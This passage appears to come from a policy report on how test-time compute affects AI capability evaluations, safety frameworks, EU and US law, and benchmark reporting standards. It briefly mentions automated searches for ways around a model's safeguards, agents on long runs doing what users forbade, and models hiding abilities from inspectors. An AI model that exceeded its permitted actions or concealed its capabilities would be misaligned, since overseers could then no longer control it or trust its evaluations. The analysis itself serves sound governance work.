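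He also argued that convenience matters, because much of the difficulty of using a lot of compute is working out how to use it well. A criminal with $1,000 to spend might waste most of it on a badly designed harness, but a ready-made mode lets them get $1,000 worth of results. Existing safeguards rely partly on putting many imperfect obstacles in an attacker's way, and a mode like this removes one of them.

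### Brown's reply

Brown accepted that extra compute can make a model far more capable. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brown argued that this was already true before Google released Deep Think, and that anyone willing to build a harness that used even more compute could get capabilities "far beyond Gemini 3 Deep Think". He inferred that Deep Think was itself a harness around models already released. If so, the new mode changed little about safety, except that casual users could now get a good harness more easily.

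A card for Deep Think would therefore have covered only one of many possible ways to use the model. A well-funded attacker could build another, and no company would publish a card for it. Brown proposed accounting for compute when first measuring the model. For example, a developer might ask how well the model could perform with $1,000 of inference and a really good harness. On this view, the more serious omission was in the original system cards, which did not show how risk changes with compute.

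Brown's general point is persuasive, but it fits this case less well than he supposed. Mowshowitz later described the upgrade as a run-time configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supports Brown's idea of a harness. But the public did not yet have Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody outside Google could have put a harness around it. Among the competing models that Google listed, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ARC-AGI-2 score, 68.8%. To match Deep Think, an outsider would have had to eliminate about half of that model's errors. That may have been possible, but showing it would take an experiment.

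Brown has a better example in mathematics. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (26 June 2026), he claims that released models have large unexplored abilities. According to the episode's summary, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry, and the publicly available GPT-5.5 could do the same with enough scaffolding and compute. This supports the idea that a model can do much more than its ordinary scores indicate. The evidence would be stronger if GPT-5.5 had disproved the conjecture before anyone knew it was false, because knowing the answer makes it much easier to choose where to search.

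Brown works for OpenAI, which also sells high-compute modes and would benefit from a rule that did not require a new report for each. But he was defending a competitor, and his own proposal would require more testing from OpenAI. On the podcast, he declined to take a position on whether developers should release models despite this uncertainty.

### Curves instead of single scores

Brown developed the argument in a June 2026 essay, which he discussed on the podcast. His main example was GPT-5.5. When OpenAI released it, people compared its benchmark scores with GPT-5.4's, saw gains of only a few points and doubted that it was much better. They changed their minds within hours of trying it. Brown attributes the small gains to the comparison giving the older model more compute, because GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer at its maximum setting.

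Suppose GPT-5.4 scores 80% after an hour and GPT-5.5 scores 82% after 20 minutes. The published gain would be 2 points. But if GPT-5.4 scores only 68% after 20 minutes, the gain at equal time would be 14 points. Brown therefore wants developers to compare models at a stated budget of tokens, money or time, or to plot performance against test-time compute.

Brown thinks it has become impractical to run each model until its score stops rising, because GPT-5.5 and similar models, with a reasonable harness, can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. He suggests testing up to an affordable budget and projecting scores at higher budgets, but acknowledges there has been little research on how to do this. Brown says in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that the abstract of his talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also calls for safety frameworks to cover "realistic high-compute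 use".

The word "realistic" matters, because the budgets Brown mentions on the podcast run from $10 to $10 million. If a developer tests 100 tasks with five attempts at each, the bill depends on the budget per attempt:

| Budget per attempt | Cost of 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| $100 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $5 million |
| $10 million | $5 billion |

A large developer could afford the testing in the second row. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which would be about $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. No company will pay for the testing in the third row, so any claim about what a model can do with $10 million must rest on very few runs or on a projection.

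### How far a projection can be trusted

Going from $10,000 to $10 million takes about ten doublings. If a developer overestimates the gain per doubling by one percentage point, the projected score will be about ten points too high, even if the score does rise by the same amount with each doubling. A projection without an error range would therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold.

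Spending $10 million instead of $10,000 also requires a different kind of system. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30 per million output tokens, so $10,000 buys at most about 333 million of them. At 750 tokens per second, the fastest speed OpenAI advertised before the model's release, one copy would need about five days to write that many. It would need about 14 years to write $10 million worth. Getting an answer in five days would mean running about 1,000 copies at once, and success would then depend heavily on how well the harness divided the work and combined the results, which a curve measured on one copy can't show.

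Long runs also raise questions about behaviour that a capability curve doesn't measure. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of doing something its user has forbidden. If the steps are independent, the chance that this happens at least once is about 1% in a job of 100 steps and more than 99.99% in a job of 100,000. A real agent might also behave differently after weeks of work, once it has summarised its history many times or found out more about its surroundings, and short tests could miss this completely.

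Brown concedes much of this in his essay. Sarah Guo, who interviewed him, cited his suggestion that the only true test of an agent on a very long task might be to run it for a year. She pointed out that companies now release new models every few weeks. A year-long test would finish long after customers had moved on to another model, so developers would need to rely on monitoring after release for at least some of these risks.

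None of this justifies going back to single scores, since a curve up to $10,000 is informative even if the rest is uncertain. The hardest part of Brown's proposal is choosing which budget should count for a safety decision. Google's own definitions are a reasonable starting point. Its critical level for chemical and biological weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, so Google would learn little about that threshold from a test with a $10 million budget. Most of its scenarios for automated AI research involve well-resourced actors, for whom $10 million may be realistic.

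### What Google's framework requires

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, Google DeepMind commits to using "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its evaluations. The aim is to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, which is close to what Brown wants. But the framework doesn't set a compute budget or explain how to determine what is appropriate, so tests costing $10 per task and $10,000 per task could both comply.

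The framework also says that evaluations should be conservative, because others may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google does in its tests. It makes a partial exception for AI research, where Google does not expect others to put in much more effort than it does.

The rules for retesting matter more to the Deep Think dispute. Version 3.0, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates to 22 September 2025, was in force at the time of the upgrade. Google summarised its process that November, saying it would reassess a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. It is hard to see how an increase from 45.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 could not meet that standard, unless Google thought puzzle scores were irrelevant to severe risks.

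Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, adds a second condition. Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The condition has a sensible purpose, because a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more dangerous. But it gives Google more discretion to skip a full assessment and means outsiders can't tell from benchmark scores whether one is due. There is no evidence that Google made the change because of Deep Think.

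Under version 3.1, Google checks for material changes in capability when it finishes a post-training run, meaning further training after a model's main training. A larger compute budget or a better harness involves no training, so it might never prompt this check. Google could still decide to test a mode that only adds compute, but a rule triggered by changes in performance from any cause would be safer.

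Google's best defence is its safety buffer. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that, if a model doesn't reach an alert threshold, later models should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google therefore doesn't have to retest after every improvement. But Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for hacking, so the buffer gave much less reassurance about an upgrade in February.

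The framework also allows for Brown's argument that similar capabilities are already available. When Google judges whether it can release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, it may consider what other public models can do. But this comes after the assessment, because Google has to find out what its own model can do before it can show that others are just as capable.

### What OpenAI tested for GPT-5.6

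Brown complained on the podcast that developers' safety frameworks generally don't settle which budget to test at, although he thought some did better than others. Two weeks later, his employer, OpenAI, took up part of his proposal. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, shows a curve across effort levels "rather than report a single score".

The card does not follow this everywhere. For example, it gives GPT-5.6 Sol a single length-adjusted score of 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of replies to clinicians, without stating the effort level. A curve across effort levels also differs from the one Brown describes, because an effort level doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. Readers need the token counts or costs to work out what the model could do with a given budget.

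GPT-5.6 also has a mode beyond its effort levels. According to Mowshowitz's review of the preview card, Max is a new, higher reasoning setting, and Ultra goes further by letting the model start sub-agents. A curve that stopped at Max would omit the gain from sub-agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, that gain accounts for most of Sol's lead over Anthropic's Mythos, which scored 88%.

For a safety decision, the missing part of the curve matters more to a claim that a model falls below a capability threshold than to a claim that it reaches one. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry. More compute could not overturn that classification, because a model that reaches a threshold at one budget can also reach it at a larger one. But OpenAI concluded that none of the models reaches "Critical", its highest level, in hacking. It reported that Sol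 and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of attacks, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. A larger budget or a better harness could overturn that conclusion, so it should come with the compute budget, a description of the harness and evidence of whether performance was still rising when the tests stopped.

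## What EU and US law requires of capability statements

Google's safety framework lets the company decide how much compute its tests use. The European Union and several American states have begun to regulate how developers of the most advanced models test them and describe the results. None of these laws requires developers to state the run-time setting beside every score they publish.

### Which models the laws cover

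The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one addition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

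The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. For many large language models, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

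Under the guidelines, run-time compute counts when a developer uses it to make private training data. Running a model takes about 2 × *P* operations per token, a third of what training takes. Suppose the developer first used a model of the same size to write 25 trillion tokens, and included the best tenth of them in its 10 trillion training tokens. It would have to count the compute for all 25 trillion, including those it discarded. This adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Developers don't have to count compute used for safety tests.

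The guidelines do not expressly mention compute that customers use after release. But the Act's explanation of training compute refers to work done "prior to deployment", so customers' use very probably doesn't count towards it.

Adding customers' compute to the total would be a poor remedy. One attempt at a task with 100 million tokens would take the invented model about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/300,000 of its training compute. A single attempt would almost never push a model over the threshold, however much it improved the result. If the Commission added up the compute used by all customers, a weak but popular model would eventually exceed the threshold. A sensible rule on run-time compute would have to be based on the amount available for each task.

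The threshold creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the group.

The rules leave a larger gap for companies that build on other developers' models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a harness involves no training, so it doesn't meet this test even if it greatly improves the model's performance. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

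### Whether training thresholds still work

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that test-time compute weakens thresholds based on training compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the EU and Californian thresholds, might use 10,000 times more test-time compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷, well above both. This would be too expensive to do for every task, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

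Caparelli Piochi makes a similar case in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 ICML poster, and gives DeepSeek-R1 as a real example. Its developer trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, which shows that a model below the EU threshold can perform very well. The example is weak evidence about test-time compute, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. Better training methods could explain the result just as well.

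The poster also claims that agents can use far more compute at run time than training the model took. That can be true of all customers' use combined, but it is very unlikely for a single job. By the estimates above, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have to process 30 trillion tokens at run time to match its training compute. An agent that makes 500 calls of 100,000 tokens processes 50 million tokens.

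Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote the most detailed reply as a fellow at MIRI, which published it in August 2026. It doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. He compared published scores of models trained with different amounts of compute and found that additional tokens helped less and less, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concluded that thresholds remain useful, but that governments should allow for what test-time compute can add.

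On a test of reasoning about long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. On GPQA Diamond, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, and the second needed 111,300. Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but his figures give a ratio of only 14. Jones measured a ratio of 15 in the board game Hex.

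If one of these rates held over larger gaps, it would multiply for each further tenfold difference in training compute:

| Gap in training compute | Extra tokens at 10 times per tenfold gap | At 14 times | At 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 14 times | 25 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | about 200 times | about 630 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | about 3,000 times | about 16,000 times |

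Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the test-time compute makes up for a thousandfold gap in training, falls between the last two figures in the bottom row. He and Portilla therefore roughly agree on the exchange rate, but they differ on how much a model can improve before it plateaus. Portilla infers from the plateaus in his data that training compute limits what extra tokens can achieve. Ord accepts that current methods often plateau, but expects companies to keep finding ways to raise those plateaus.

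Portilla's data can't settle this. He averaged the best scores of different models at each token level, so his curves don't show how any one model's score changes as its token budget rises. They also leave out repeated attempts, which greatly improved some scores in AISI's tests. For most closed models, he had to rely on outside estimates of training compute.

Counting tokens may also overstate the compute needed to make up for less training. Models with less training compute tend to be smaller, and smaller models use less compute per token. If the less-trained model has a third as many weights, generating ten times the tokens takes only about 3.3 times the compute.

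How well extra tokens substitute for training also varies by task. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. Portilla suggests that extra tokens substitute for training better when tasks are easier, though he had too few benchmarks to show this. If he is right, that would be reassuring if the most dangerous tasks are also the hardest.

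Ord suggests that governments could set a second, lower threshold for models that have had further training to reason at length, or rely more on capability tests with large compute budgets. He notes that the EU could adopt capability thresholds under the existing Act, but California would need a new law. Capability tests measure the risk more directly than training compute does, but a regulator has to run them well, and a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists.

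The EU threshold may also be too broad. The independent experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice under the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Raising the threshold would exclude many ordinary models, but also more of the models that could become dangerous with a large run-time budget.

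### Verifying an international cap

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement under which countries would stop trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they know how to do so safely. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. It would also require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP.

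Inspectors could verify these limits by monitoring chips and data centres, without measuring what any model can do. But suppose the countries want to prevent anyone from matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. At the GPQA rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 200 times as many tokens to match it. That may be too expensive for a commercial service, but a government could easily afford it for a few important problems.

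The countries could allow for this by lowering the cap. If they expected someone to use 1,000 times the ordinary number of tokens, they would need a cap of about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the GPQA rate. If each tenfold increase in tokens instead required a cap ten times lower, the cap would be 10²³ FLOP. Both estimates assume that performance keeps rising over the whole range. If it levels off sooner, the cap could safely be higher.

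They could also try to limit run-time compute directly, but this is harder to monitor. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while Ord points out that operators can spread run-time computing over many sites. It can also be unclear what the computing is for, since a data centre running a model could be serving customers or producing training data for the next model. Portilla considers producing training data the more serious challenge to thresholds, because a developer could use a model's best slow answers to train a successor that gives equally good answers quickly.

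Enforcing a cap on capability itself would require tests, and a country could stay under the cap by submitting results from a small token budget. Inspectors would need to raise the budget themselves, choose the harness and be allowed to train the model on the test tasks. Even then, the experiments with locked models suggest inspectors could miss a well-hidden ability.

Falling costs would also make an old result less reliable. Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimates vary widely. Some of that decline comes from newer models, whose development the agreement would restrict, so costs might fall more slowly under a cap. Inspectors would still need to repeat their tests as harnesses improved and computing became cheaper.

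### How developers must test in the EU

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives much more detail. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek weren't on the list in September 2026. Developers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show that they comply.

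Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model. Examples include changing test-time compute, adjusting tools and scaffolding, and training the model further. Signatories' elicitation must also be at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model, and must match how signatories expect customers to use it.

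These last two requirements can call for very different token budgets. If a product stops at 1 million tokens but a criminal group could afford 100 million, a test at the product's setting meets only one requirement. To meet the other, the developer also has to test with 100 million tokens.

The chapter gives no figure for this in tokens or dollars. Its standard for protecting a model from theft describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer could use the same group as a starting point for its hacking tests, but the chapter doesn't require this, and a government could spend far more.

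Other provisions make it harder to get a low score by giving the test too little time or compute. Testing teams must have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the tests did not bring out everything the model can do.

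Signatories send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities and how scores differed between test settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This information should help the office notice when a score came from a small budget or when many runs ended at the token limit. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

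The chapter lists an increase in test-time compute as a possible reason to update the report. A developer that deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. This requirement is broader than the check in Google's current framework, which is done after further training.

If Google offered its February 2026 Deep Think upgrade in the EU, and the improvement materially undermined its earlier safety case, then under this rule Google should have finished a new assessment before offering it. Google published no model card for the upgrade, but it could have sent the AI Office a confidential report, so the missing card doesn't show that Google broke this commitment. The code also allows a signatory acting in good faith to deliver a full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

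Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as using flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reporting whether any of five attempts succeeded. Both practices are useful, but five short attempts can still miss a capability that would appear in one long attempt.

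### What developers must tell the Commission truthfully

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the developer intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

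The word "negligently" means the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. A developer could be negligent if it reported a score from a small token budget as the most its model could do without checking the budget. A true score could also be "incomplete" if the developer left out the setting used, particularly if the Commission had asked how the test was run.

This rule covers replies to the Commission, so a misleading claim in an advertisement or launch post would not break it. But developers must also write documentation, and keep it up to date, to help companies that build products on their models understand what the models can and can't do. A seriously misleading description could break that duty and also lead to a fine.

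The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the Commission can also access a model to evaluate it and require corrective measures. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts. The Commission could therefore rerun a disputed test with a larger budget instead of relying on the developer's figures. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

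### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

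Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they face penalties for not following those frameworks. A framework that promises an appropriate test budget therefore has some legal force in California, although a vague promise is hard to enforce.

A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest belief based on a careless test may not be enough. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to the larger developers. That is very little for the largest AI companies, so publicity may matter more to them than the fine. SB 53 also protects some employees who report violations, which could be important because outsiders rarely know which test results a company chose not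 to publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The attorney general will be able to sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. Their effect on the accuracy of capability statements will depend on whether auditors examine token budgets and raw results as well as written policies. An auditor who sees only the policy could confirm that a company promised to use enough compute, but not that it did.

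### Consumer protection

The main US federal rule on claims about benchmark scores is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, and it expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them.

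In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the underlying model was suited to academic writing, and independent testing had found 53% accuracy on more general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The advertised accuracy didn't apply to the way many customers would use the product. Run-time settings can cause a similar problem, though this case concerned the kind of text.

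For a first violation of section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek civil penalties if the company violates the order. Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims to consumers. It covers advertising that would fall outside the Commission's powers over AI developers, but it doesn't protect businesses that buy AI services.

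### A score from a setting that is not on sale

Suppose a developer announces that its model solves 60% of the problems in a programming test. The model used 100 million tokens per problem, but the developer's product limits it to 1 million, and with that limit it solves only 30%.

Consumer law is the most likely to apply. The company could argue that its claim was about the model and was true. The FTC could reply that a reasonable customer would expect roughly the same performance from the product, and that getting only half of it would matter to someone choosing what to buy. A prominent statement that the product scores 30% would make the FTC's case very weak. A footnote giving only the token budget might not help the company much, since few customers could work out what it meant for them. Courts have not yet ruled on benchmark scores obtained with a run-time setting that customers can't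 use.

The AI Act would apply if the company gave the same figure to the Commission as a measure of the product's performance, or left the setting out of documents that other companies relied on. SB 53 would probably not apply, because a programming score is not normally a statement about catastrophic risk.

### A risk finding from a small token budget

Suppose the developer says its model is too weak to carry out a serious cyberattack. The model scored 30% on a hacking test with 1 million tokens, below the developer's danger threshold of 50%, but it would have scored 60% with 100 million.

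A signatory of the EU code would very likely have broken its commitments if realistic attackers could afford the larger budget, even if its report stated the 1-million-token limit accurately, because the code covers the quality of the test as well as its description. If the developer described 30% as the model's ceiling in reply to a request from the Commission, it could also face a fine for supplying misleading information. It is uncertain which budget the developer should have used, because the code gives no figure.

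In California, the result would depend much more on what the company knew and said. If it had seen the 60% result and kept quiet, it could hardly claim good faith. If it had never tried a larger token budget, it would have to show that stopping at 1 million tokens was reasonable. That became harder to argue after March 2026, when AISI published evidence that much larger budgets improved recent models' results in hacking tests. A company that said only that its model scored 30% at 1 million tokens, and that the model might do better with more, would probably not have made a misleading statement.

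From 2027, New York's law would probably cover the same false statements, with higher penalties for repeated violations. Consumer law would be less useful, because the people at risk from a cyberattack are often not the developer's customers.

### A default lowered without notice

In the last case, a developer lowers its product's default effort from high to medium and tells nobody. The product now fails more often, although customers can still select high effort.

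The EU code is a poor fit for cases where a company reduces test-time compute. Its examples of material changes include an increase in test-time compute but not a decrease, and a weaker product rarely undermines a finding that the model is safe. SB 53 does not apply unless the company also made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a company that supplies a digital service to consumers over time may change it only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason, and it must tell them clearly. If the change harms their use of the service more than slightly, they can normally end the contract, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. It is untested whether letting customers raise a lowered effort setting satisfies this exception, especially if higher effort uses up their monthly allowance faster.

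In the United States, the FTC would have the strongest case if the company kept advertising scores achieved at high effort after lowering the default. Without such claims, the FTC would have to show that the company's silence was deceptive. Anthropic's March 2026 change to Claude Code would be harder for the FTC to challenge than the hypothetical one, because Anthropic published a release note and, according to Cherny, showed users how to opt out.

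An authority could prove the change much more easily than customers could. Customers would need thousands of test runs to detect a small fall in accuracy, while an authority that can demand documents could ask for the configuration records and the company's tests from before the change.

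## Standards for reporting an evaluation

EU and American law mostly lets developers choose how to report a test. Several voluntary standards are more specific about which settings a report should include, but they vary widely in how much they cover compute.

### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should name the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, and describe how they elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers. They should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. A token budget would come under elicitation, which developers should describe "in sufficient detail".

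STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer that stops its test at 1 million tokens and discloses this could get full marks even if attackers could afford 100 million. Readers would at least know about the limit and could discount the result.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing AI 800-2, broader guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and still linked to it in July, so NIST had probably not replaced it by then.

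The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to report reasoning effort alongside results and to document the number of attempts, the scoring method and the company serving the model. Its guidance does not cover tests of agents, and it refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft, for advice on harnesses. This omission is significant because the harness can matter most for agents.

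*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common protocol for measuring the effect of test-time compute. It treats a score as a property of the whole system, including the prompt, the stopping rule and the method of choosing a final answer. ARC Prize can enforce its rules more easily than the others because it controls what appears on its leaderboard.

| Standard | Compute | Harness and elicitation | Attempts and scoring |
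|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Part of the description of elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques | Number of runs, uncertainty, scoring method, details of the graders |
| International Network | Reasoning effort | Prompts, safeguards, provider, every setting tried and why | Number of attempts, how they combine into a score, checks on automated graders |
| Hariri and colleagues | Total cost in a stated unit, with speed and memory reported separately | Prompt, sampling settings, search method, stopping rule | Number of samples, how the system picks an answer, treatment of ties and invalid answers |
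| ARC Prize | Cost per task, with a stated cap of $10,000 per run, which all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded | Standard and developer-specific harnesses labelled separately | On ARC-AGI-3, actions needed compared with people |

The International Network says that evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but that the purpose of the test determines whether they should also use the same prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. This reasoning helps with the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two scores, because it implies that the Standard and adapter scores suit different purposes. A report therefore needs to state the purpose of a test as well as its settings.

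Most published results fall well short of these standards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The records come from a community database, so some settings that developers published elsewhere may count as missing. Results can also rarely be compared across organisations, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one organisation.

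### A token limit can decide the ranking

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested whether the best model at one token limit is also the best at another. They ran four downloadable models on 2,017 questions at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They marked a run wrong if the model reached the limit before giving an answer.

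On GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B came first with 62.4% and gpt-oss-20b came second with 48.6%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b came first with 94.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B was no longer in the top two. A report that left out the limit could accurately rank either model first.

The paper's abstract claims statistically significant reversals on all three benchmarks, but the evidence for the other two is weaker. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b overtook Llama 3.3 70B at 4,096 tokens by 70.8% to 67.1%, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.11). On GPQA, its final lead was one point. An earlier change of leader on GPQA has better support. The small Llama 3 8B led at 512 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B led clearly at 1,024.

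Unfinished answers explain much of the effect. With a 4,096-token limit on GPQA, Qwen3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 0.5%. On MATH-500 with the same limit, gpt-oss-20b scored highest overall, but Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 86.7%, on the questions that all four models finished. The overall ranking is more useful to a buyer whose product has a strict token limit. Ranking the models only on questions they all finished is a better comparison of their reasoning, although it leaves out many of the harder questions.

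Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models sometimes got a question right under one token limit but not under a higher one. Llama 3 8B did this on 19.1% of GPQA questions, even after they excluded unfinished replies. They attribute this to overthinking, but their design makes that doubtful. The limit only cuts a reply off, and they set the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time. A reply that finishes within 512 tokens should therefore be identical under a limit of 1,024.

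Unless the prompt also mentioned the limit, variation between runs is a more likely cause. The International Network warns that such variation persists at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The study ran each model only once per question at each limit, so it can't separate this variation from a real effect of the higher limit.

### Reporting repeated attempts

When a model makes several attempts at each question, a single average hides how its successes are distributed. Hariri and colleagues propose reporting the share of questions on which at least *t* of *k* attempts are correct, for every *t* from 1 to *k*. If *p*_q is the chance that one attempt at question *q* succeeds, and there are *Q* questions, this share is

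*S*_k,t = (1/*Q*) × Σ_q Σ_j C(*k*, *j*) *p*_q^*j* (1 − *p*_q)^(*k*−*j*),

where *j* runs from *t* to *k* and C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* attempts out of *k*.

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. With ten attempts per question, the first model solves 99.9% of the questions at least once but solves only 0.1% on all ten attempts. The second scores 50% on both measures. An attacker who needs one success would prefer the first model, and a business that needs dependable answers would prefer the second.

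In one of their experiments, Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to each of 120 competition mathematics problems. The strongest configuration on single attempts, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, gave these results:

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 75.6% |
| At least one of 80 answers correct | 91.7% |
| Most common answer correct | 78.3% |
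| Answer the model was most confident in, on average per token, correct | 65.8% |
| All 80 answers correct | 43.3% |

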